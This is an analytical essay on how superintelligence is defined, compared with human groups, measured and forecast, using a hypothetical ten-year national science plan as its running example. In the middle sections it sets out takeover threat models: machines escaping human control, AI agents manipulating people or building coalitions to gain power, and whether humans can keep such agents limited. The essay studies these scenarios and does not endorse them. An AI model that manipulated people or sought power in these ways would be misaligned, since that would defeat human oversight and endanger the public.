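# Superintelligence as the Point Where Humans Stop Being the Most Capable Thinkers, and How to Plan for It

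## What the definition says and where it came from

Philosophers and computer scientists use "superintelligence" to mean a system that is more capable than people across the kinds of thinking that matter. They disagree about which people to compare it with, which kinds of thinking count and how large its lead must be. Companies and researchers have recently added competing definitions, but nearly all definitions rank the system against people.

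Superintelligence begins at the point after which people are no longer the most capable thinkers. This threshold depends on how people compare with other thinkers, so people may be exactly as clever on the day it is crossed as they were the day before. Similarly, a surveyor who wants to know whether a mountain is the highest in the country has to measure the other mountains too.

The definition is awkward for planners because it gives no fixed level of ability to prepare for. It does identify what will change, which is humans' position as the most capable thinkers. Most plans tacitly depend on that position.

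### From Turing to Yudkowsky

The worry that machines might surpass people is older than the definition. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing warned that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do. Wilks (2019), in a lecture on the dangers of AI, quotes Turing's remark that even if people kept such machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at the right moments, they should still "as a species, feel greatly humbled". Turing was already treating being surpassed by machines as separate from losing control of them, though later writers often conflate the two.

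In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) imagined machines taking on the hardest problems of science, so that "human scientists might have to take a back seat". The machines would also make useful political and economic suggestions. He thought it desirable that there should eventually be only one such oracle, controlled by the United Nations, and guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

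Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities" of even the cleverest person. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than any person could, and the better machine could repeat the step. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Human intelligence would fall far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, takes this argument as the starting point for a long philosophical analysis.

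The word "need" matters there because people could go on inventing, but their inventions would no longer be the best available. Good also said the machine would be the last necessary invention provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often drop this condition, but Vinge (1993) quotes it in full in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

Good's argument has a gap. His definition compares the machine with individual people, however clever, but large teams design advanced machines. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, put the number of engineers who work on a new computer chip at about 400. A machine could outperform each of those engineers and still design worse chips than they do together. For an intelligence explosion to follow, the machine has to outperform the whole organisation, which is a good deal more than Good's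 definition requires.

A planner can accept the definition without accepting the intelligence explosion, which is a forecast about what happens after the threshold. Chalmers distinguishes three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", the only level he calls superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Humans stop being the most capable thinkers at AI+. The claim that AI++ will follow is a separate premise in his argument and needs its own support. He also concedes that his scheme assumes intelligence is a single real property by which systems can be ranked, and that someone might reasonably deny this.

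Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, set a lower bar than Good, dropping the word "far" and writing only of entities with "greater than human intelligence". He said he would be surprised if they arrived before 2005 or after 2030. His better-known claim, that nobody can predict what lies beyond that point, is about forecasting and isn't part of the definition. He thought the most capable thinkers might be computers, but they might also be large networks together with their users, people working through very close computer interfaces, or people whose intellect biologists had improved. He thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already, in 1993, get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence. If so, some people with machines might become the most capable thinkers before machines alone did.

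Vinge also distinguished between speed and quality. He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind of human quality that runs much faster. Strong superhumanity is a difference in the quality of the thinking. To illustrate it, he asked whether a thousand years of dog thoughts, run at high speed, would ever add up to one human insight. For a planner, speed alone is disruptive enough, because a machine that can do ten years of human thinking in a month would overtake a ten-year human programme even if its ideas were no better.

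Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book made the term familiar, has worded the definition in more than one way. In 1998 he required an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, and he counted wisdom and social skills among them as well as creativity in science. He left open what the intellect was made of and whether it was conscious, but he excluded companies and the scientific community. Bostrom argued that although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and are worse than a single brain at many tasks. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. This is a sensible reason not to call a company superintelligent, but it doesn't settle whether a machine must outperform companies to count as superintelligent. The phrase "best human brains" suggests that it need not.

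*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces Bostrom's looser 2014 wording, under which a superintelligence is an intellect whose thinking "greatly exceeds" that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom offered this definition only tentatively. It replaces the earlier comparison with the best human brains with one to "humans", and the list of fields with "domains of interest", without specifying whose interest. Both versions require a wide lead ("much", "greatly"), so humans could stop being the most capable thinkers some time before anything met either definition.

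Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, filled in the steps. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, grades a machine's performance in any one domain on a ladder:

- subhuman: worse than most humans;
- par-human: about as good as most humans, better in some places and worse in others;
- weakly superhuman: better than all humans most of the time, and than most humans all of the time;
- strongly superhuman: better than all humans by a significant margin;
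- optimal: impossible to improve on.

A superintelligence is strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in every cognitive domain. The definition includes "optimal" to cover cases like noughts and crosses, where no amount of intelligence can beat a competent person, who can always force a draw.

Yudkowsky then says what the lead would mean in practice, and his text is the most demanding of these. The system would still make mistakes. For example, it could not count the hydrogen atoms in the Sun exactly. But no person or group could tell in advance which way its estimate would be wrong, because the estimate would already account for any reason they could think of. Similarly, if a person can see a better way for the system to reach its goal, the system will very probably not take the worse one. An organisation might still catch the machine's errors under Good's or Vinge's wording, but under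 Yudkowsky's it could do so only by luck.

### A rank and a scale

None of these definitions gives the system a score. IQ tests give people one, but the computer scientists Legg and Hutter point out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that it only measures a person's standing relative to a larger group. A relative score works for people, who are fairly alike, but it works badly for machines, because some might outperform others by many orders of magnitude and their overall distribution shifts with every advance in technology. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure, and they reached one after collecting and examining more than 70 existing definitions, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026).

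Their short version is that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this exact, they picture an agent and an environment taking turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number for how well things are going. Chess, a maze and a market all fit this pattern. The agent's result in one environment is the total reward it can expect to collect there, which they cap at one. The agent's score is the weighted sum of its results in every environment that a computer program could describe. Simpler environments count for more, and each extra binary digit in the shortest program that describes an environment halves its weight.

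That calculation makes no reference to people. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, gets a very low score, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue is useless in the rest. A crude program that only remembers which actions have earned rewards would score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that always picks the action with the greatest expected future reward, has the highest score. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can carry out the calculation it requires. For a related reason, nobody can work out the exact score of any other agent, and Legg and Hutter acknowledge that scores can only be approximated.

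On such a scale, the threshold is the point where some machine's score passes that of people, but a change in the weights can move it. In an invented case with two environments, a machine scores 0.9 in the simple one and 0.3 in the complex one, while people score 0.6 and 0.7. If the simple environment carries three quarters of the weight, the machine leads by 0.75 to 0.625. If the two count equally, people lead by 0.65 to 0.6. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, object to the measure's weighting. They welcome the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments, but they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be the real ones. Their objection seems right for a planner's purposes, because a ministry cares about the environments it will actually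 face, and few of those are simple.

An absolute scale therefore still requires choosing which abilities matter, but it provides a fixed mark. The same machine can meet a relative definition at one time and fail it later, because people improve with better tools and training. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, describes the extreme case, in which people could in theory match a superintelligence at any task by building one and using it. The report keeps the Legg-Hutter score as a background idea, a continuum of machine intelligence, but defines its two main terms by comparison with people.

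One of those terms is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which broadly means AI that does most thinking tasks about as well as a person. Genewein and colleagues set it at roughly the level of the median human. They use superintelligence to mean AI that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually every task. The gap between the two is wide, and the best human thinkers would still be more capable than an AGI at the median. The first AGI would nonetheless far exceed people at many tasks, because current systems already do and it would inherit their strengths. Excellence in one field does not count as superintelligence under any of these definitions, so the report rules out AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A system that equaled human experts in every field but exceeded them in none is harder to classify. No person has ever had that breadth,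 and the report calls such a system arguably a form of superintelligence, placing it between AGI and superintelligence as defined above.

Survey researchers have also had to distinguish machines that match humans from machines that surpass them. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked AI experts about machines that could do most professions at least as well as "a typical human", and then about machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. One expert replied that he or she could not tell what a typical human was. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance of getting from the first stage to the second within two years and a 75 per cent chance within thirty. The forecasts are now dated, but they show that respondents treated matching people and surpassing them as separate events, possibly decades apart.

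### What rank means for a plan

Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, observed that every invention, philosophical idea and scientific theory so far has come from a human mind. Planners always leave some long-term questions for later, when people will know more, and they assume that the best judgment available then will be human. They have had no reason to write this assumption down, because human judgment has been the only kind available.

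Suppose a government office is drafting an ordinary ten-year national science plan. The plan pays for several thousand doctoral places and a new laboratory, sets up a council of senior scientists to advise on priorities, and schedules a review in year five, when the science minister will decide which programmes continue. Crossing the threshold would undermine three of the plan's assumptions.

The doctoral places and the laboratory are planned on the assumption that people will do the research. A student who starts in year two finishes around year six, and the country recovers the cost over the student's career. If AI crosses the threshold in year four, that student graduates into a field where people no longer do the best work. AI has already moved some way in this direction. Genewein and colleagues list AI runs that constructed a proof about the equations of fluid flow and drafted patches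 for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system, and they expect such work to become cheap.

The council assumes that senior scientists are the best advisers on what to fund. Past the threshold, a machine would be a better adviser, though it might still be unreliable. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the money had gone to a different programme, and Dominitz and Manski stress that collecting more data of the same kind does not solve this problem. They see no sign that the current approach to AI will beat people at such problems, which is a fair reason to doubt that today's methods will produce a better adviser on funding. It is a weaker reason to think the council's assumption is safe for ten years, because a machine could become the best adviser without solving the problem, as long as it handled it less badly than the council does.

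The year-five review assumes that the minister decides, which depends on both legal authority and the ability to tell a good recommendation from a bad one. Legal authority doesn't change when machines overtake humans, so the minister's signature is as valid in year eight as in year one. Ministers have rarely known more science than their advisers, but to judge a recommendation they could always turn to other people who did. Past the threshold, nobody they could ask would know more than the machine. Good's answer in 1962 was to put the oracle under the United Nations and let people go on giving the orders. Vinge thought this hopeless, and wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

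## Choosing which people, which abilities and what margin to compare

Whether the minister still has anyone to turn to in year eight depends on whom the machine has overtaken. If it outperforms every scientist taken singly, a panel of scientists may still give better advice. If it outperforms panels too, no human adviser is better. The definitions from Good onwards leave much of this open, and a planner can see how much by rewriting each one as a sentence with six blanks:

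> System S beats group G on tasks T by margin M, at cost C and within time L.

Even S can be ambiguous, because a machine can run as one copy or as many. Genewein and colleagues count millions of copies working in parallel as a single superintelligence, which makes their very high bar somewhat easier to reach. Most of the disagreement is about G, T and M. Authors often leave C and L unspecified, which in effect allows any cost and any length of time.

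The same exercise works for AGI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has collected several definitions of it. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans" at most economically valuable work. This fills in T, gives only a vague G and leaves the rest blank. Another definition in the collection is a sum of money, $100 billion, which fills in none of the blanks because it doesn't compare the system with anyone.

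### Which people

Good, Vinge and Bostrom (in 1998) compared the machine with individuals. Google DeepMind did the same in a 2023 scale of AGI levels, which METR also lists. A system at the top level, "Superhuman", outperforms 100 per cent of skilled people individually, but it might not outperform them working together.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a set of proposals on taxes, working hours and safety rules, uses a harder comparison. According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, it defines superintelligence as AI capable of "outperforming the smartest humans" even when those humans have AI to help them. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, wrote that the systems would outperform the smartest humans but didn't mention that the humans would have AI help. *OpenAI unveils New Deal blueprint for superintelligence* says they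 would outperform "the collective brilliance of humanity". These reports describe three different events, so an official who relied on the press could have prepared for any of them.

If the people in the comparison can use AI, the threshold rises as AI improves. Suppose an expert scores 60 on a test of research judgment, the best AI scores 70, and the expert working with that AI scores 78. A year later, a new AI scores 80. That would beat last year's pair, but the expert now uses the new AI, and together they score 85. The AI's score has risen by ten points, but it is still behind because the pair's score has risen by seven.

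OpenAI's threshold requires a machine to outperform people who have AI assistance. If they can use the same machine, an expert who accepted its every answer would match its score. Read strictly, then, the threshold is met only when the expert makes the machine's work worse, by overruling it when it is right or by slowing it down. The threshold comes much sooner if people have only older or weaker AI, so a definition that mentions AI assistance needs to specify which AI they can use.

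Genewein and colleagues considered a definition similar to the strict reading and called it "human obsolescence." A system would meet it once it did virtually as well alone as with a large group of people. They rejected this definition, partly because people might still add something to the AI's work until the AI was far into the superintelligent range. They also thought the name was misleading, since somebody would still have to put the system to work on things that people find worthwhile.

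Their own solution was to hold the people's tools constant. They ask the reader to imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as work in a specialised research field or a large corporation, spending ten years on a single problem with the technology and textbooks of 2010. The 2010 limit prevents the experts from building a superintelligence and handing it the problem. A superintelligence reliably does better than such groups, perhaps ten times faster. At that speed, even with only 10,000 experts in the group, the machine has to surpass 100,000 years of expert work in one year. This standard doesn't change as technology improves, but nobody can assemble the group, so any verdict will rest on an estimate of what it would have achieved.

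Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, also compare AI with humans working without it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe a "Superhuman AI Researcher" as roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have a team of the world's best researchers with no AI. This is easier to picture than a comparison set in 2010, but a real company would be choosing between automated researchers and human researchers who use AI.

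For the science office, I would not choose one of these for every purpose, a planner might say, and that seems right.

A frozen group suits uses that span years, such as a forecast or a clause that takes effect when AI passes some mark, because the meaning of the mark won't change over time. A group with current tools suits judging whether the council still adds anything, because the council will be using those tools.

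The economist Glen Weyl, of Microsoft Research, rejects the idea that superintelligence would be new. In a talk reported in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said that it has existed for thousands of years, because corporations, democracies, religions and cultures do things that people can't do on their own. One of his examples is Kaizen, the system Japanese manufacturers adopted after the Second World War. Managers couldn't teach every worker everything about a car, so they gave each one carefully chosen information about the wider process, and the workers became better at improving their own steps.

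If G is the best individual, Weyl is right, which is a good reason for a planner to choose a larger G. Carmakers outperformed every individual engineer long ago, but humans remained the most capable thinkers because a carmaker's employees do its thinking. A minister who consults an institution is still consulting people, who can explain their part of the reasoning or object to it. If G consists of large organisations, Weyl's institutions count as part of the human side, and a machine would still have to outperform them. Weyl also argues that digital systems become dangerous when engineers separate them from people, because the systems lose the feedback that keeps them stable. That claim is about how to build AI and could be true whatever G is.

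The largest G is everyone. In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms "collective human expertise". His "full" AGI performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, whereas Genewein and colleagues put AGI at the median person. A machine could therefore be well past Genewein and colleagues' threshold for AGI but well short of Aguirre's. Some writers on AI risk use "overwhelming superintelligence" for a system far more capable than humanity as a whole, and let "superintelligence" alone include weaker machines.

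On any single problem, beating all of humanity may be little harder than beating the best large organisation, because eight billion people can't usefully work on one proof. Genewein and colleagues allow for this by defining a hypothetical group that can draw on the entire human population and uses either its best member or a team of the best size, whichever does better. The difference in difficulty between beating humanity and beating an organisation is larger when the machine has to outdo people at everything at once, or when people are working against it. Even then, humanity's strength is limited to what people can coordinate, which is much less than the sum of their abilities.

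### Which abilities

Most definitions require superiority on virtually all cognitive tasks, and some specify what share counts as "virtually all". AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses 95 per cent of the jobs that people in the United States can do remotely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires AGI to cover 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Such allowances are sensible because a single task that is hard to automate could otherwise delay the threshold for years. But the exempted tenth of a job might be the part that matters most. If a science adviser's exempted tasks include noticing that a proposal rests on faked data, people still have an important role after the machine has passed the threshold.

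Other authors focus on abilities that would change who holds power. Bostrom's 2014 book lists six strategically important tasks: amplifying intelligence, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A machine good enough at amplifying intelligence could use that ability to acquire the other five. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "advanced capability" to mean outperforming the best humans at tasks that, when done very well, bring significant power in today's world. *Summary existential risk from power-seeking AI* gives his examples as scientific research, engineering, persuasion and manipulation, and business, military and political strategy.

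*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a 2025 post on an AI safety forum, narrows the tasks further and enlarges the group. It proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" AI agents, which are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. World-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen tend to have the relevant skills. They can predict how people and groups will behave, persuade and manipulate them, delegate, and build coalitions. They can also make plans that run for years, gather the resources for them and adjust when the situation changes.

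The author singles out these skills because an agent with enough of them can get people to supply the skills it lacks. For example, a machine that is very bad at physically solving a Rubik's cube can pay or persuade somebody to solve it. So an agent could endanger humanity without being an AGI under most definitions. The author expects no existential risk from AI agents until they reach at least human level at strategy. After that, people are safe only if the agents' goals are compatible with human interests or if people accurately model and limit what the agents can do. In the author's view, humanity loses on the day someone creates a strategically superhuman agent that meets neither condition.

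AI systems might not become skilled at strategy and at AI research at the same time. Systems that improved other AI systems very quickly would have to learn about people mostly from records rather than from real-time interaction. The author can imagine such systems never becoming superhuman strategists within realistic resource limits, but considers this implausible.

The post acknowledges that its milestone is as vague as the others, and claims only that it comes closer to the heart of the problem than "AGI" or "superintelligence" does. That limited claim is fair. "Better than the best groups at strategy" is no easier to measure than "better at everything", but it gives a planner a specific ability and comparison group to look at.

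A commenter saw a problem whether or not the human groups in the comparison may use strategically capable AI. If they may, the bar keeps rising, and even very powerful AI might never clear it. If they may not, the conclusion looks too strong, because an agent with bad goals and no limits could still be weaker than people assisted by AI. The author accepted a moving bar, since human strategic capacity changes anyway, as it did when crowdfunding gave people a new way to coordinate. The commenter then suggested that people might stay safe by keeping the bar ahead of AI. The author agreed in principle but had little hope for this, because AI systems could copy most of the improvements, except brain-computer interfaces and genetic enhancement.

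Another commenter imagined an agent on a laptop that met neither safety condition and had hardly any money, and argued that humanity would surely not have lost the day someone switched it on. The author replied that the definition concerns action in a particular situation, not skill at reasoning, so the laptop agent is strategically superhuman only if it has the resources to rival the most capable human groups. The commenter wasn't fully persuaded. They suspected that even the most capable groups aren't very powerful without a lot of resources, but thought an AI with superior strategy and $10 billion "could do a fair bit of damage".

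The reply meets the objection, but it changes what the milestone measures. If resources count, software can cross the threshold when someone gives it a budget, even if it thinks no better than before. That makes the milestone useful for deciding how much money and access to give a machine, but less useful for ranking thinkers, which requires giving both sides the same resources. How far strategic skill turns into power is a separate question.

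Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* includes a type of threshold based on what a machine could make rather than how it ranks against people. A machine meets the threshold if it has enough engineering skill to make a particular thing, such as infrastructure that quickly copies itself. A planner who fears one specific outcome may find this more useful than any comparison with people.

The science office needs at least two lists of tasks. The doctoral places depend on who does the best research, and a machine could become the best researcher while remaining clumsy with people. The minister's review depends on the minister judging a recommendation on its merits, and a machine that was mediocre at science but brilliant at persuasion would be the more serious problem there. A single threshold for "virtually all tasks" would miss both cases.

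### What margin, cost and time

On Yudkowsky's ladder, a weakly superhuman adviser still loses to people now and then, so it can be useful to have good people check its advice. A strongly superhuman adviser leads everyone by a significant margin, so checking would rarely find anything to correct. The definition of M therefore has to include how often the machine wins as well as by how much, and the word "significant" leaves both undefined.

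The AI Futures Project has the most exact rule. An artificial superintelligence is as far above the best humans as twice the distance between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. To measure these distances, the forecasters first ask what share of the relevant population a performance would exceed. They then convert that share into standard deviations, the usual unit of spread, on a bell curve. Writing *s* for the result, the rule is:

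*s*(machine) − *s*(best human) = 2 × [*s*(best human) − *s*(median)]

The median score is zero, so the machine has to score three times as high as the best human. If the best human is one in a thousand, that person is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, and the machine has to be about 9.3 above it. If the best human is one in a million, the figures are about 4.8 and 14.3. The required score would therefore rise with the size of the profession. To prevent this, the forecasters redefine "the median professional" as the median of an imagined population in which everyone who took the SAT, the American university admissions test, has trained for the task.

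On a bell curve, about one person in a hundred billion billion would score 9.3 standard deviations above the mean, and only roughly a hundred billion people have ever lived. The forecasters know this and suggest imagining samples from parallel Earths. The rule doesn't work as a measurement, since nobody knows whether talent follows a bell curve that far out. It is still better than "greatly exceeds", because it ties the lead to a gap that most professionals have some idea of from experience, the one between the best person in their field and an ordinary one.

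The margin required for a milestone can change while its name stays the same. In its earlier work, the AI Futures Project required a Superhuman AI Researcher to match what a company's best researchers could do if they were thirty times as fast and thirty times as numerous. By December 2025, the system only had to match the best researchers' productivity. The group's forecasts from before and after that change are therefore for different milestones.

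Cost can matter as much as the margin. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI allows a system to cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Genewein and colleagues estimate, conservatively, that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of four each year. At that rate, a machine that did expert work at a thousand times the human price would take a little under four years to come within the Institute's limit. In a ten-year plan, a definition that ignores cost could therefore be met almost four years earlier than one that caps it.

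Time limits have a similar effect. If a machine needs a month to match what the council produces in an afternoon, it can replace the council for the annual budget but not in an emergency meeting.

### One machine, two verdicts

Suppose the office tests an AI adviser on several hundred pairs of old research proposals. For each pair, the adviser has to pick the project that turned out better, without seeing the results. Guessing would be right half the time. In this example, whose figures are all invented, the median council member is right 60 per cent of the time and the best member 68 per cent. The whole council, with its staff and its present AI tools, is right 75 per cent of the time, and the new adviser 77 per cent.

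| Blank | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| System S | One copy of the new adviser | One copy of the new adviser |
| Group G | The best council member, without AI | The whole council, with staff and present AI tools |
| Tasks T | Picking the better of two proposals | Picking the better of two proposals |
| Margin M | Any lead | Twice the gap between the best and the median member (16 points) |
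| Cost C | Up to five times the cost of the people | Up to five times the cost of the people |
| Time L | One month | One month |
| Score needed | Above 68 | 91 |
| Verdict at 77 | Passes | Fails |

If the adviser meets the limits on cost and time, it has overtaken people in version A but is nowhere near doing so in version B, and both verdicts are correct. It would still pass version A if the office changed only the group, because it beats the whole council by two points. It would fail if the office changed only the margin, because it would then need 84. People arguing about whether this adviser counts as superhuman therefore disagree about the margin (M), though they might spend a long time debating the group (G) before they noticed.

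Version B may also set a threshold that no machine can reach. Luck affects which projects succeed, so perhaps no adviser, however intelligent, could pick the winner more than 85 per cent of the time. No machine would then reach 91 per cent, and the office would go on believing that people were unsurpassed at the task even after a machine had reached the 85 per cent limit. Yudkowsky's definition avoids this by accepting optimal performance where improvement is impossible. A planner who sets a wide margin needs a similar exception. The 16-point margin is also cruder than the AI Futures Project's standard deviations, though an office can at least calculate it.

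### What wording does to forecasts

Forecasters also choose different people, abilities and margins to compare, sometimes without noticing. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. They asked some of them about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked others about the full automation of labour, which arrives when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted the machines.

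The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and every occupation by 2116. This gap is odd, because an occupation consists of tasks. Once machines can do every task, they should already be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a similar gap in the 2016 survey, in which researchers gave an even chance of machines reaching the task milestone in about 45 years and full automation in 122.

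Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may have answered about adoption despite the instructions. Before the question about occupations, respondents had also estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to go, most often in computer and mathematical work. It seems plausible that people who have just thought of a job that is hard to automate will give a later date for all jobs.

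The form of the question also affected the answers. Respondents asked for the year when every task would reach a 50 per cent chance put it 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for the probability for fixed years put it 34 years away. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the questions about tasks and occupations, and gives the median expert's view as a 20 per cent chance by 2048 and 80 per cent by 2103. This range is a reasonable way to show uncertainty, but some of its width comes from differences between the questions rather than uncertainty about the future.

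Even work on this problem mixes up definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports the 69-year gap but misstates the first question as asking when machines could match a typical person in most professions. That question comes from a different survey, by Müller and Bostrom. It sets a much lower bar than the question the researchers answered, which specified "every task" rather than most professions, and "better" rather than as good as a typical person.

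The 2023 answers are already out of date as predictions. Respondents expected AI to need about 22 years to prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish. Within three years AI had constructed the proof about fluid flow that Genewein and colleagues list. They also list a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum speed-ups, written in a form that a computer can check. But the effect of wording appeared in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and faster progress would not remove it.

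The Forecasting Research Institute put a question about AGI to a panel in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, within the limits on tasks and cost described above. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they would, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, said 2047. These dates are for agreement that AGI exists, which could come some time after AGI itself. A footnote to the results instead describes the milestone as the first year in which a commercial system does better than the best people at nearly all non-physical work, which is a harder test than beating the 90th percentile.

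Other forecasters expect much earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. This definition excludes physical work, which may bring the date forward, but the respondents were also different. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the group, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals who expect the milestone by 2040 and think it might have horrible consequences.

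In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. If the science plan starts in 2027, that date falls in its first year, whereas the panel's median of 2050 falls well after the plan ends. The dates differ partly because of wording, since the 2027 forecast covers only AI research and compares the machine with people who have no AI.

But Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. This milestone is harder than the panel's AGI in most of the blanks, but they expect it sooner, so the gap comes from a disagreement about AI rather than from wording. The office has to weigh the evidence behind both forecasts. Of the two groups, only Lifland and colleagues had METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as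 its historical rate.

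## Testing whether the threshold has been crossed

The science office can test today's machines against its own people without first choosing between 2027 and 2050.

### A test the office can run

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, proposes a scale whose top level is superintelligence. The name refers to the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by how much energy they can use. To reach the top level, a system has to beat groups of human experts at many kinds of task. Adapted to an office, the method has six steps:

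1. Draw tasks at random from the office's own files and sort them into kinds, such as ranking proposals, checking budgets and spotting faked data.
2. Before anyone sees a result, write down how many tasks of each kind to use, what lead will count as a win, and which version of the machine to test, including its tools.
3. Give the machine and the comparison group the same tasks, time, budget and tools.
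4. Remove anything that shows who did the work, shuffle the answers, and give them to graders who took no part.
5. Calculate the standardised margin for each kind of task.
6. Count the share of kinds on which the machine wins. Chojecki calls this share "coverage".

The fifth step starts from the lead, which is the machine's score on a task minus the people's score on the same task. The standardised margin is the average lead divided by its standard error:

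*standardised margin* = *average lead* ÷ (*standard deviation of the leads* ÷ √*number of tasks*)

The standard error is roughly how much the average would vary if the office drew a new set of tasks. A machine wins a kind of task if its margin reaches a cut-off. Chojecki suggests a cut-off of 2, which matches the usual 95 per cent standard of statistical significance.

Suppose the machine leads the council by 4 points on average at ranking proposals, and the leads on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 10. On 20 tasks the standard error is 2.24 and the margin is 1.79 standard errors, so the machine fails. On 40 tasks the standard error is 1.58 and the margin is 2.53, so it passes. The machine is no better in the second case, but the office has more evidence. The verdict changes at 25 tasks, where the margin reaches 2. The number of tasks therefore has to be put in writing beforehand,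 or someone who wants the machine to pass can keep adding tasks until it does.

The standardised margin also measures how sure the office can be of a lead, but is a poor guide to its size. With the same spread, a lead of half a point reaches the cut-off on 1,600 tasks. An office that cares about wide leads should therefore require a minimum lead in points as well as the cut-off.

In the earlier example, the AI adviser was right on 77 per cent of the pairs and the whole council on 75 per cent. Suppose the office used 400 pairs and only one side was right on 80 of them, the adviser on 44 and the council on 36. The standardised margin is 0.9, so the adviser's lead could easily be luck. The office would need about 2,000 pairs to reach a margin of 2. The adviser's nine-point lead over the best single member would pass on the original 400 pairs, even if the two disagreed on a third of them.

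Chojecki asks for at least five tasks of each kind, which is too few for a cut-off of 2. On five tasks, a machine exactly as good as the people would pass about 6 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent on a large sample. For superintelligence he requires coverage of at least 95 per cent and a win on every kind of task, and he acknowledges that the second condition makes the first redundant.

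Either rule needs a lot of tasks. Suppose a machine has a true lead of 4 points on each of 20 kinds of task, with the same spread as before. If it were tested on 40 tasks of each kind, chance would keep it below the cut-off on about six kinds, and it would reach 95 per cent coverage less than once in a hundred attempts. With 100 tasks of each kind, it would reach that coverage more than nine times in ten. Chojecki's top level has further conditions, several of which concern how fast a system improves itself. These conditions matter for forecasting, but the office can ignore them when it only needs to know whether a machine is ahead today.

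### Research with checkable answers

In mathematics, machines have beaten the hardest comparison group, which is everyone in the world with no time limit, on two problems nobody had solved. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed.

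The share of open problems that machines can now solve is unknown, because nobody drew the problems in these proofs at random from a list of open ones, and companies have little reason to announce their models' failures. The share probably varies by field. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) said in October that autonomous agents had yet to achieve a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

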